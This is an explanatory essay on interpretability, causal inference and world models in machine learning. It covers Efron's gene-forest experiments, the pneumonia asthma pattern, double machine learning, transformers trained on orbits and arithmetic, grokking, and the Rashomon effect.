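Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, argues that prediction is easier than finding out which variables matter, which he calls attribution. Part of the reason is that noise in the outcome being predicted can outweigh the error from a poor estimator. For example, with 25 draws from a bell curve with variance 1, the sample median has a 57% larger expected squared error than the sample mean as an estimate of the curve's centre. As a prediction of the next draw, its error is only 2% larger, because nearly all of the error comes from the randomness of that draw.

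Efron's main example uses the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, of whom 52 had prostate cancer and 50 did not. Efron split the men at random into two groups of 51, fitted a random forest of 100 trees to one group, and tested it on the other. The forest misclassified one man, an error rate of 2%. Over 100 random splits, the average error rate was 3.7%.

The forest used 348 of the genes in at least one split. The software ranks genes by how much their splits helped separate patients from controls, and gene 1031 ranked well above the rest. Efron removed it and trained a new forest, then did the same with the top five genes, the top ten, and so on.

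| Top genes removed | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 348 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among 51 men | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

After Efron removed all 348 genes, the new forest used 364 others and made no mistakes. He then removed those 364, and a third forest, trained on the remaining 5,321 genes, made one mistake.

The small differences between these counts are probably due to chance, since random splits of the full data gave anywhere from 0 to 7 errors. The experiment is strong evidence against reading the forest's ranking as a list of the genes that matter. Three forests with no genes in common predicted about equally well, and a scientist would have gotten a different list from each. A gene on one of these lists also need not be a cause of cancer. A tumour presumably changes the activity of many genes, so many of the useful ones may be effects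 of the cancer.

Efron also tried the lasso, a linear method that sets most weights to zero and so relies on a few strong predictors. It made 13 errors on the same test set. But when Efron fitted it to all 102 men, the 29 genes it ranked highest all differed strongly between patients and controls. The lasso predicted much worse but gave a more useful list of genes to investigate.

### How many informative variables each task needs

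Efron uses an idealized gene study to show how much prediction and attribution differ. The genes are independent. $N_0$ of them are equally active in sick and healthy people, and the other $N_1$ are slightly more active in the sick, all by the same amount. As $N_0$ grows, accurate prediction is possible if $N_1$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N_0}$, but attribution requires $N_1$ to grow in proportion to $N_0$.

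The square root comes from how signal and noise grow when we add up all of a new patient's gene readings. Every informative gene shifts the total in the same direction, so sickness changes the total by an amount proportional to $N_1$. The random variation in the genes partly cancels, so its standard deviation grows only as the square root of the number of genes. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about the same for 100 informative genes among 10,000 uninformative ones as for 1,000 among a million. Efron's prediction rule gives more weight to genes that looked informative in past patients, which improves accuracy but does not remove the square root.

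In attribution, each gene has to stand out individually. Suppose we compute a test statistic $z$ for each gene, and that $z$ follows the bell curve $f_0$ for uninformative genes and $f_1$ for informative ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a gene with a given $z$ is informative is

$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{N_0}{N_1}\cdot\dfrac{f_0(z)}{f_1(z)}}.$$

Let both curves have variance 1, with $f_0$ centred on 0 and $f_1$ on 3. A value of $z = 3$ is 90 times as likely for an informative gene as for an uninformative one. With 100 informative genes among 10,000 uninformative ones, a gene with $z = 3$ has a 47% chance of being informative. With 1,000 among a million, the chance falls to 8%, even though prediction is no harder. Keeping it at 47% would require 10,000 informative genes among the million uninformative ones.

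Real genes are correlated and differ in how informative they are, so these rates are only a guide. But they help explain how a forest could lose hundreds of its best genes and still predict well, since no single gene was essential to the total.

### Testing on later patients

A random split can make a predictor look more dependable than it is. Efron repeated the cancer experiment, this time training on the patients and controls with the lowest ID numbers and testing on those with the highest. The forest now made 12 mistakes instead of 1, and its error rate rose from 2% to 24%. A boosted ensemble's error rate rose from 4% to 28%.

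Efron suggests that the ID numbers follow the order in which the men enrolled, and that the laboratory's methods changed slightly over time. A singular value decomposition of the controls' data gives some evidence for this, because the second component rose with ID number, although the patients' data had no such trend. If he is right, some of the patterns the forest learned reflected when the men enrolled rather than whether they had the disease. A random split can't reveal the problem because it puts men from every period in both the training and test sets.

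Efron built an artificial study in which this certainly happens. One subject arrives each day for 400 days, alternating between treatment and control, and the researchers measure 200 genes. Each gene usually carries no information about treatment, but occasionally has a 30-day episode in which it separates the treated subjects from the controls, in a direction chosen at random. When Efron held out 80 random days, a forest had an error rate of 19%, because most test days fell close to training days. When he held out the last 80 days instead, the error rate was about 45%, barely better than guessing. The forest therefore looks fairly accurate on the usual random test set even though no gene has a lasting connection with treatment.

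Older methods can drift too. The error rate of a logistic regression predicting deaths among very sick newborns at an African hospital rose from 20% in the first year of data to 22% in the second. Efron conjectures that predictors built from many weak patterns are more prone to drift than those built from a few strong ones. The newborn and cancer studies fit this idea, but they differ in too many other ways to test it.

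### Asthma and the risk of death

The pattern that led pneumonia models to rate asthma as protective would have lasted as long as hospitals kept sending asthmatics to intensive care, so drift was not the problem with these models.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the 1990s pneumonia project. On one of its data sets they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.) The researchers still chose logistic regression. As Caruana and colleagues recount, they had seen the asthma rule in a readable model trained on the same data and assumed that the networks had learned it too. They could have fixed that error, for example by retraining without asthmatics, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody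 had noticed. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home.

This worry later proved reasonable. About twenty years afterwards, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with two-variable terms on 9,847 of the patients. The model found the asthma pattern again and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get care sooner and get more of it. The earlier rule-based model had not revealed the lung disease or chest pain pattern. In the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he believes the 1990s network had learned the chest pain pattern without anyone knowing.

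The curves also revealed quirks in the records. Risk was lower for patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, probably because doctors don't order it for people who look healthy. The heart-rate curve was flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered 0 for anything normal.

The asthma pattern can be correct for predicting deaths and still be dangerous for deciding treatment. Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma, 20% of asthmatics who get ordinary care, and 5% of asthmatics in intensive care. If every asthmatic goes to intensive care, the death rate for asthmatics in the data is 5%. An insurer forecasting deaths under current practice needs that figure, so Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model correct for actuarial use. A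 doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic home needs the 20% figure, which isn't in the data.

A readable model makes the pattern easy to find and edit, but it can't show an asthmatic's true risk at home. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. In the invented example, deleting the term would give an asthmatic the same predicted risk as any other patient, 10%, which is half the true risk at home. Redrawing it correctly takes medical knowledge from outside the data. Retraining without the asthma variable has less predictable results, because correlated variables can take over part of its effect.

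### When a black box's curve is a causal effect

None of this rules out using black boxes to study causes. Zhao and Hastie start from a coincidence between a common way of plotting a black box and a standard formula in causal inference. The plot is the partial dependence plot. To draw one for air pollution in a model of house prices, a program sets pollution to the same value in every row of the data, leaves the other columns alone, and averages the model's predictions. It then repeats this for other values. If $g$ is the model, $x_S$ the chosen value and $X_{iC}$ the other variables in row $i$, the height of the curve is

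$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_S, X_{iC}).$$

The causal formula is Pearl's back-door adjustment, which gives the average outcome if someone intervened to set a variable to $x_S$:

$$E[Y \mid do(x_S)] = \int E[Y \mid x_S, x_C]\, dP(x_C).$$

If $g$ accurately predicts the average outcome for given inputs, the two formulas agree. But the adjustment gives the causal effect only if none of the other variables is an effect of the one under study and together they block every "back-door path". Blocking these paths roughly means accounting for all the common causes of that variable and the outcome. Including the wrong variable can also open a closed path. So an analyst needs a causal diagram as well as an accurate model, and can't get the diagram from the data.

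Zhao and Hastie try this on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that pollution doesn't affect the other variables, such as crime and distance to the city centre, and that those variables cover all the common causes. Under these assumptions, the curves from three tree ensembles suggest that pollution has little effect on prices until it reaches about 0.67 on the data set's scale, where prices drop. The study that collected the data had assumed a smooth relationship. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution causes the drop or whether the data missed a common cause. One of the three curves also behaves oddly there.

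Even a correct causal curve could mislead a doctor about asthma. Under the hospitals' policy, asthma leads to intensive care, which lowers the risk of death. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) separates a variable's total effect, which includes its effects through other variables, from its direct effect. In the invented example, asthma's total effect is to lower the risk from 10% to 5%, but its direct effect, with ordinary care held fixed, is to raise it from 10% to 20%. The doctor needs to know the direct effect but can't learn it from these data because all the asthmatics received intensive care.

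### Forests inside a causal estimate

Often a researcher wants only one causal number, such as the effect of a drug, and needs the rest of the model only to remove the influence of other variables. In that case nobody has to be able to read the rest. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, show how to use black boxes for this purpose. Their main example has two equations:

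$$Y = \theta D + g(X) + U, \qquad D = m(X) + V.$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $D$ is the treatment, $\theta$ is the effect of $D$ on $Y$, and $X$ is the other variables, which may influence both $D$ and $Y$. $U$ and $V$ are noise. The functions $g$ and $m$ can be arbitrarily complicated.

Suppose $Y$ is days in hospital, $D$ is the dose of a drug, and $X$ is how sick the patient is relative to the average. Each unit of the drug shortens the stay by one day, so $\theta = -1$. Sickness lengthens the stay by $g(X) = 2X$, and sicker patients get more of the drug, with $m(X) = X$. Let $X$ and $V$ both have variance 1. A regression of stay on dose alone gives an effect of 0, because the longer stays caused by sickness exactly cancel the drug's benefit.

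We can still misestimate the drug's effect if we train a forest to learn $g$, subtract its predictions from $Y$, and regress what remains on the dose. A good predictor usually accepts some bias to reduce its variance. If the forest learns $1.8X$ instead of $2X$, the part of the sickness effect it missed is still correlated with the dose, and the estimated effect of the drug is −0.90.

Double machine learning also predicts the dose from the patient's sickness, and uses only the part of the dose that this prediction misses. If this second forest is also 10% off and learns $0.9X$, the estimate becomes −0.98. Two forests do much better than one because the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors. Errors of around 0.1 in each forest multiply to 0.01, roughly the size of ordinary sampling error with 10,000 cases.

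The forests must also predict cases they were not trained on, because overfitted noise can otherwise bias the estimate. The usual method fits the forests on one half of the data, estimates the effect on the other half, swaps the halves, and averages the two estimates. In a simulation by Chernozhukov and colleagues, the method was approximately unbiased with two forests but badly biased with one, even though the true $g$ was smooth and involved only a few variables.

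This division of labour avoids much of the conflict between prediction and explanation, but it still requires judgement. The researcher specifies the causal model and uses black boxes for the parts that nobody needs to interpret. In *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) apply the method to an online labour market to estimate how a task's pay affects how quickly someone takes it, after allowing for the task's written description. Reasonable choices of learning algorithm gave substantially different answers, enough to change the economic conclusion. They also stress that the method cannot replace careful reasoning about causal assumptions. If doctors chose the dose partly by a symptom that nobody recorded, the estimate would be wrong even if both forests were perfect.

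### Causal answers without one readable model

Breiman hoped that simple models would help reveal which variables cause an outcome. Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that causal questions don't need a single model, whether simple or complex. To estimate what a treatment did for one person, Rudin prefers to find people who are almost identical except for the treatment and compare their outcomes. A program can use predictive models to decide which similarities matter most, but the user can inspect the matches directly.

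To find which variables matter, Rudin's group trains many good models on many resampled versions of the data and reports the range of importance each variable receives. This is better than trusting one model, because models can differ in the variables they use. Each of Efron's three forests, for example, used genes that the others did not.

A matched comparison is easy to follow, but it needs the same assumptions as the other methods. If we matched each asthmatic with someone of the same age, blood pressure and temperature who didn't have asthma, the asthmatics would still die less often, because they would have received better care. An analyst has to know about the care to interpret the comparison correctly.

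All these methods estimate effects without describing the process that produces them. The blog post *When thinking about causal inference, mechanistic or process models are important* (2025) objects to reserving the term "causal inference" for such methods. Its example is a pharmacological model that divides the body into compartments and uses a differential equation to track a drug's movement between them. That model is causal too, since it predicts what happens over time if someone raises the concentration in one compartment. If the equation is right, it also gives predictions for doses that no patient in the data received.

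## When neural networks learn shortcuts instead of the known law

Nobody knows all the rules that determine pneumonia deaths or house prices, so it is hard to tell how far a model of either is from the truth. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network on data generated by a known law, such as gravity or addition, and checking whether the network learned it.

### A transformer trained on orbits

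Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. They gave the network coordinates but no masses, velocities or forces. It predicted new systems very well, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from repeating the planet's last known position.

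They then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a small new dataset) to output the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. As a control, they used similar labels for a simple nearest-neighbour method with the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs. From its predictions, the search found Newton's law all five times.

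Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The particular formulas probably mean little, because a formula search returns something even when the predictions follow no simple law. The control also had an advantage over the network, which could not have worked out a light planet's mass from coordinates because the planet's orbit hardly depends on it. To address this, the researchers included two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits depend on both masses. The formula for this network was $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which is still wrong.

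In a smaller test, they gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in an orbit and 10 of its 450 force values, without saying the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other 440 were poor.

### How the inductive-bias probe works

A network might fail on a single quantity, such as force, for incidental reasons. The inductive-bias probe is a broader test. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to pick some functions over others when several fit the data. If a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, anything new it learns about orbits from a few examples should depend on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the state.

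The probe is easiest to follow for Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The network sees only lists of moves, and the state is the board they lead to. Different orders of moves can produce the same board. Vafa and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and draw 100 labelled move lists.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on those 100 examples.
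3. Record its predictions for other move lists.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of move lists.

Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the prediction for move list $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ the board. The two scores are

$$\text{respects state} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$
$$\text{distinguishes state} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\big).$$

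The probe needs both scores because a network that always output 1 would respect the state perfectly but never distinguish anything. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

The transformer's top choice of Othello move was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. The same design without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. After learning to play, four other network designs got better at respecting the board, but all five got worse at distinguishing boards.

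The likely reason is that training rewarded only legal moves, and many different boards allow the same legal moves. The transformer's distinguishing score was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the incorrect boards often still had the correct set of legal moves.

Random labels are a harsh test, though, because a network that tracked the board accurately but treated similar boards alike would score lower. Othello training helped a lot on more natural questions. After fine-tuning, the trained transformer correctly identified which player had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one.

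For orbits, the state is a list of six continuous numbers, so the labels are random linear functions of that list. The researchers measured how far apart the network's predictions were for two points and compared this with the distance for an oracle that learns from the true state. The distances would match if the network relied on the state, but they didn't. The network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

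### Ellipses instead of forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, random at first, so the network had to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. To check whether it had, Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, a linear regression from a network's internal numbers to some quantity of interest. The probe recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Without accurate positions for two bodies, a network can't work out the distance $r$ between them, which it needs to compute $1/r^2$.

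They switched to continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, which stopped small errors from building up. With a context of 100 positions, the network still did not clearly represent forces. Probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, but they recovered the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse with 0.998. When the context was cut to the last two positions, probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

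Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short interval $\Delta t$,

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\, \frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one adds the star's pull. This shortcut works only if every star has the same mass $M$, as in this experiment. In the original simulations, the star's mass varied tenfold, and two positions aren't enough to determine it.

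The network with the long memory had learned something like Kepler's laws, which are correct for one planet and a fixed sun. The force-based network matched Newton more closely but predicted less accurately, because it was more sensitive to noise than a curve through many points. The original training data fit Kepler's laws as well as Newton's, because Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, which made every simulated path an exact ellipse.

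A later experiment suggests that the model that forecasts motion best need not be the one that predicts forces best. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained similar transformers on two-body systems and fine-tuned each on 25 force labels per orbit. They scored the predicted force directions by their cosine similarity to the true ones. The plain transformer averaged 0.34. The best of nine versions reached 0.54, though this figure comes from a single pretraining run. That version used positions relative to the star and an extra training objective about how each body moves over time. A different version gave the best ordinary forecasts, with less than half the squared error of the version that predicted forces best.

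### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Arithmetic is a convenient test for language models because its law is known. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. To find which neurons affected the answer, they replaced each neuron's activation with its value from a different problem and measured how the answer changed. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to explain most of the model's performance.

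Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. That neuron can't single out 158 on its own, but if a second neuron raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 160, and a third raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158 gets all three boosts.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered accuracy on other problems less. When the model made a mistake, it was usually because the relevant rules raised the right answer's score too little, not because there were too few of them. In saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, the rules built up gradually during training, with no sign of a different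 method before or after.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined nearly the same models and described a single algorithm. In their account, a model represents a number as a point on a helix, made of a straight line plus circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. It adds two numbers by combining their helices into the helix for the sum. They tested this on GPT-J by replacing its activations for a number with the fitted helix. This raised the right answer's score 86% as much as the real activations did. The fit was worse for some other tasks, including integer division.

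These two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. For example, a neuron that favours answers ending in 8 is a narrow rule in one account and a readout of part of the circle with period 10 in the other.

Studies from 2026 offer some evidence that language models do arithmetic with rules of thumb and some that they use general procedures. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds that the rules of thumb in three Llama models mostly stay the same whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B reuses one addition mechanism for hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, it would first compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. That looks more like a general procedure than a collection of special cases. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific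 Heuristics* (2026) acknowledges that rules of thumb and exact calculation may coexist in one model. The Llama models in these studies date from 2024, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may work differently.

### Addition on a circle

A small network can learn an exact and compact algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training, and the network learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

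The method resembles adding on a clock. To add 7 hours to 8 o'clock, turn the hand 240 degrees for the 8 and 210 more for the 7. The total of 450 degrees is one full turn plus 90, which is 3 o'clock. The network does this at five speeds at once. For inputs $a$ and $b$, it gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\Big), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\},$$

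where the $\alpha_k$ are weights. At the right answer, every cosine equals 1. A single slow rotation ($k=1$) would barely separate the answers, since the numbers on either side would score 0.998. With the five speeds weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score −1.97.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the calculation. Deleting the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved the predictions. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) ran a similar test on networks trained on modular arithmetic in invented languages, and again a few frequencies were sufficient and necessary.

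Even this network uses rotations instead of the schoolbook rule, which is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. The two methods are equivalent. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes another algorithm, nicknamed "Pizza", that some networks learn for the same task.

### What separates the two outcomes

In the modular case, the network memorised its training pairs early but did badly on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking. The rotation mechanism had been growing gradually beforehand, and the jump came as the memorised answers faded. It did not happen without weight decay, a form of regularization that keeps shrinking all the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as a competition between memorising and general circuits, in which weight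 decay favours the more efficient one.

More training and weight decay do not always lead a network to learn the full law. Pythia's narrow rules only became more established as training went on, and Vafa and colleagues' models learned shortcuts despite weight decay. The task probably explains part of why modular addition turned out differently. One short procedure covers every case of modular addition, and the alternative is a large table. For orbits and Othello, a model can predict almost perfectly without learning the full law.

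What a model learns also depends on the form of its input. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that the tokenizer (the program that splits text into units) determines whether models trained on addition from scratch develop periodic features like those in the clock method. When each number is a single unit, several strategies work, and the outcome varies randomly with the optimizer. The models Nikankin and colleagues studied read multi-digit numbers as single units, which hides the digits that column addition needs.

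Changing the training objective can also help. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers on Rubik's Cube to predict the cube's state as well as the moves. Probes could then recover the state more accurately, and the models gained more from later training.

The evidence is strongest that input format, memory length and regularization affect which solution a network learns, because researchers changed these directly and saw the solution change. Comparing a one-layer network trained on modular addition with a language model is much less informative, because the two differ in size, data and task.

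### What a failed match can mean

The law may be present in a form that the researcher didn't look for. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives an example from an Othello network. Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty were right only 76–79% of the time, but they did better when researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "theirs" for the player about to move. The network also uses its internal board to choose moves. When researchers edited that board, the predicted moves became legal for the edited position, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Yet an Othello network can still make little use of the board when it learns something new from 100 examples.

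Fine-tuning can also fail because of the task chosen for it. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, and its internal representations came to resemble a world map. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After fine-tuning on questions about angles, the network could use the new cities in the other tasks to a significant extent, but the same pretrained network fine-tuned on distances could not.

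Video models have a similar problem. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) finds that five of six models reproduced all the physical laws tested when given two seconds of earlier footage. A generated video can still look wrong if the model does not retain how things were moving at the start.

None of this makes the orbit network usable in practice. If someone fine-tuned it on a few force measurements, it would predict forces poorly, whatever its activations contain. A network that fits ellipses would also mispredict the planet's path if a second heavy star passed by, because the path would no longer be an ellipse.

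A learned model is much easier to compare with a known law when it is written out explicitly. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), language-model agents investigate simulated worlds and submit the laws they find as computer code with an explanation. For a two-dimensional world with gravity, one agent submitted a force proportional to $1/r$ instead of $1/r^2$ and explained that Newtonian gravity takes this form in two dimensions, which a physicist can check without probing the model's internals.

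## Why an accurate simple model often exists, and when it does not

A physicist can check a one-line force law because a law that short happens to fit. For loan defaults or pneumonia deaths, nobody knows in advance whether a short model could predict as well as a large ensemble. Breiman argued in 2001 that a short model usually predicts less well, but Rudin, starting from an observation in the same paper, argues that for many problems one can usually match the ensemble.

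### Breiman's case for complexity

Breiman concluded that accuracy generally requires complexity and called this the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better. Linear regression gives a fairly clear picture of how the inputs relate to the outcome, but it usually predicts less accurately than a neural network. Breiman also graded single trees above forests for interpretability but below them for prediction. Breiman's advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". If a model represents nature badly, conclusions drawn from it may be wrong, however clear the model is.

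The observation that Rudin builds on concerns near-ties. Suppose there are 30 variables and we want the best linear regression that uses five of them. There are $\binom{30}{5} = 142{,}506$ candidates, and generally many have a squared error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrates this with three equations:

$$y = 2.1 + 3.8x_3 - 0.6x_8 + 83.2x_{12} - 2.1x_{17} + 3.2x_{27}$$
$$y = -8.9 + 4.6x_5 + 0.01x_6 + 12.0x_{15} + 17.5x_{21} + 0.2x_{22}$$
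$$y = -76.7 + 9.3x_2 + 22.0x_7 - 13.2x_8 + 3.4x_{11} + 7.2x_{28}$$

Each equation implies a different set of important variables. Only $x_8$ appears twice, and its weight is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights, and the runs ended in 32 different solutions with about the same test error.

Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. In his 2001 paper, he used it to argue against statisticians who draw conclusions about nature from a single model that passes the usual checks.

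### How many good models are there?

Rudin argues that when very many different models predict about equally well (a large Rashomon effect), some of them are probably simple, so there should rarely be a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity in such cases.

To make this precise, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set. Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of models, $\hat L(f)$ the training error of model $f$, and $\hat f$ the model with the lowest training error. For a margin $\theta$, the set is

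$$\hat R(\mathcal F, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal F : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta \}.$$

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to the Rashomon set. If 300 of Breiman's 142,506 equations were within the margin, the ratio would be about 0.2%.

If the simple models were a random draw from the complex class, a large ratio would make it likely that at least one of them is good. With a ratio of $r$, the chance that $k$ random models are all bad is about $(1-r)^k$. If 1% of the class is good, 459 simple models are enough for a 99% chance that at least one is good. But simple models aren't chosen at random, so Semenova and colleagues also give a geometric argument.

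### The packing argument

Suppose every good complex model has a simple model within distance $\delta$ of it, where distance is how much two models' predictions differ. If the Rashomon set contains a whole ball of radius $\delta$ around some model $f$, then every model within $\delta$ of $f$ is good, including the simple model near $f$. If the set has room for several balls that don't overlap, each one contains a different simple model. A larger Rashomon set has room for more balls, and so guarantees more simple models.

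For such balls to exist, a small change in predictions must cause only a small change in error. Formally, moving a distance $\delta$ must change the error by at most $K\delta$, for some constant $K$. The ball around the best model then lies inside the Rashomon set whenever $\theta \ge K\delta$. The argument therefore depends mainly on the approximation condition, because an accurate simple model exists if simple models come close to the best complex one.

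With one variable this is easy to satisfy. If the risk of death rises with age along a curve from 0 to 40%, a step function with $N$ steps can stay within $40/(2N)$ percentage points of the curve, so four steps are enough to keep the error within five points. With $d$ variables it can be much harder. Semenova and colleagues list a standard result for step functions with $N$ pieces on a fixed grid, in which the error shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$. Halving the error then takes twice as many pieces for one variable, but 1,024 times as many for ten. A tree isn't limited to a fixed grid, so it may need far fewer pieces, especially if only a few variables matter. A GAM avoids the problem if the variables act separately. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

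Semenova and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in 38 public data sets. They estimated the Rashomon ratio for trees seven levels deep and compared it with the performance of five common algorithms, including logistic regression and random forests. When the ratio was large, all five performed similarly and generalized well, but they sometimes also performed similarly when the ratio was small. Semenova and colleagues still suggest a test that takes little computation. If several standard methods reach about the same accuracy, it is worth searching for a simple model that matches them.

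The "large" ratios were around $10^{-37}$ or $10^{-38}$ percent. They are probably this small mostly because of the labels on the leaves. A full tree with seven levels has 128 leaves, and a random yes/no labelling gives every leaf its best label with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-37}$ percent. So a ratio of $10^{-37}$ percent could mean that about a third of all tree shapes are good once each leaf predicts the majority label among its cases.

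The Rashomon set's margin of five percentage points is a more serious limitation. On half of Breiman's ten data sets, the forest beat a single tree by less than that. A model can therefore belong to the set and still lose as much accuracy as one would expect from the supposed trade-off with interpretability.

### From noisy outcomes to simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes the near-tie among so many models to noise in the outcome, meaning that cases with the same recorded inputs can turn out differently. For example, whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on whether they find a job, which nobody knows at release. The paper's explanation has four steps.

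1. **Noise makes a model's error more variable.** Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and we then flip each recorded answer with probability 20%. It is now wrong on $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 26\%$. An error rate of $e$ has a variance of $e(1-e)$ per case, so the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

2. **Higher variance makes training error a poorer guide to error on new cases.** For $n$ training cases, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the true error of every model in the true Rashomon set $R$ exceeds its training error by at most
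$$\frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\varepsilon}},$$
where $R$ contains the models whose error on the whole population is close to the best possible, and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance among them. With 1,000 cases, a million good models and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, raising $\sigma^2$ from 0.09 to 0.19 raises this limit from 6.6 to 9.1 percentage points.

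3. **The analyst notices the gap and chooses a simpler class.** On four data sets, cross-validation selected shallower trees as the researchers flipped more labels.

4. **The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio.** On 19 data sets, the ratio fell as trees got deeper or linear models used more variables. By the packing argument, an even simpler model may then do about as well.

Step 4 is weak without step 3, in which validation shows that the simpler class predicts at least as well as the more complex one. The ratio is the share of models in a class that are close to the best in that class, so a class whose only model is useless has a ratio of 100%.

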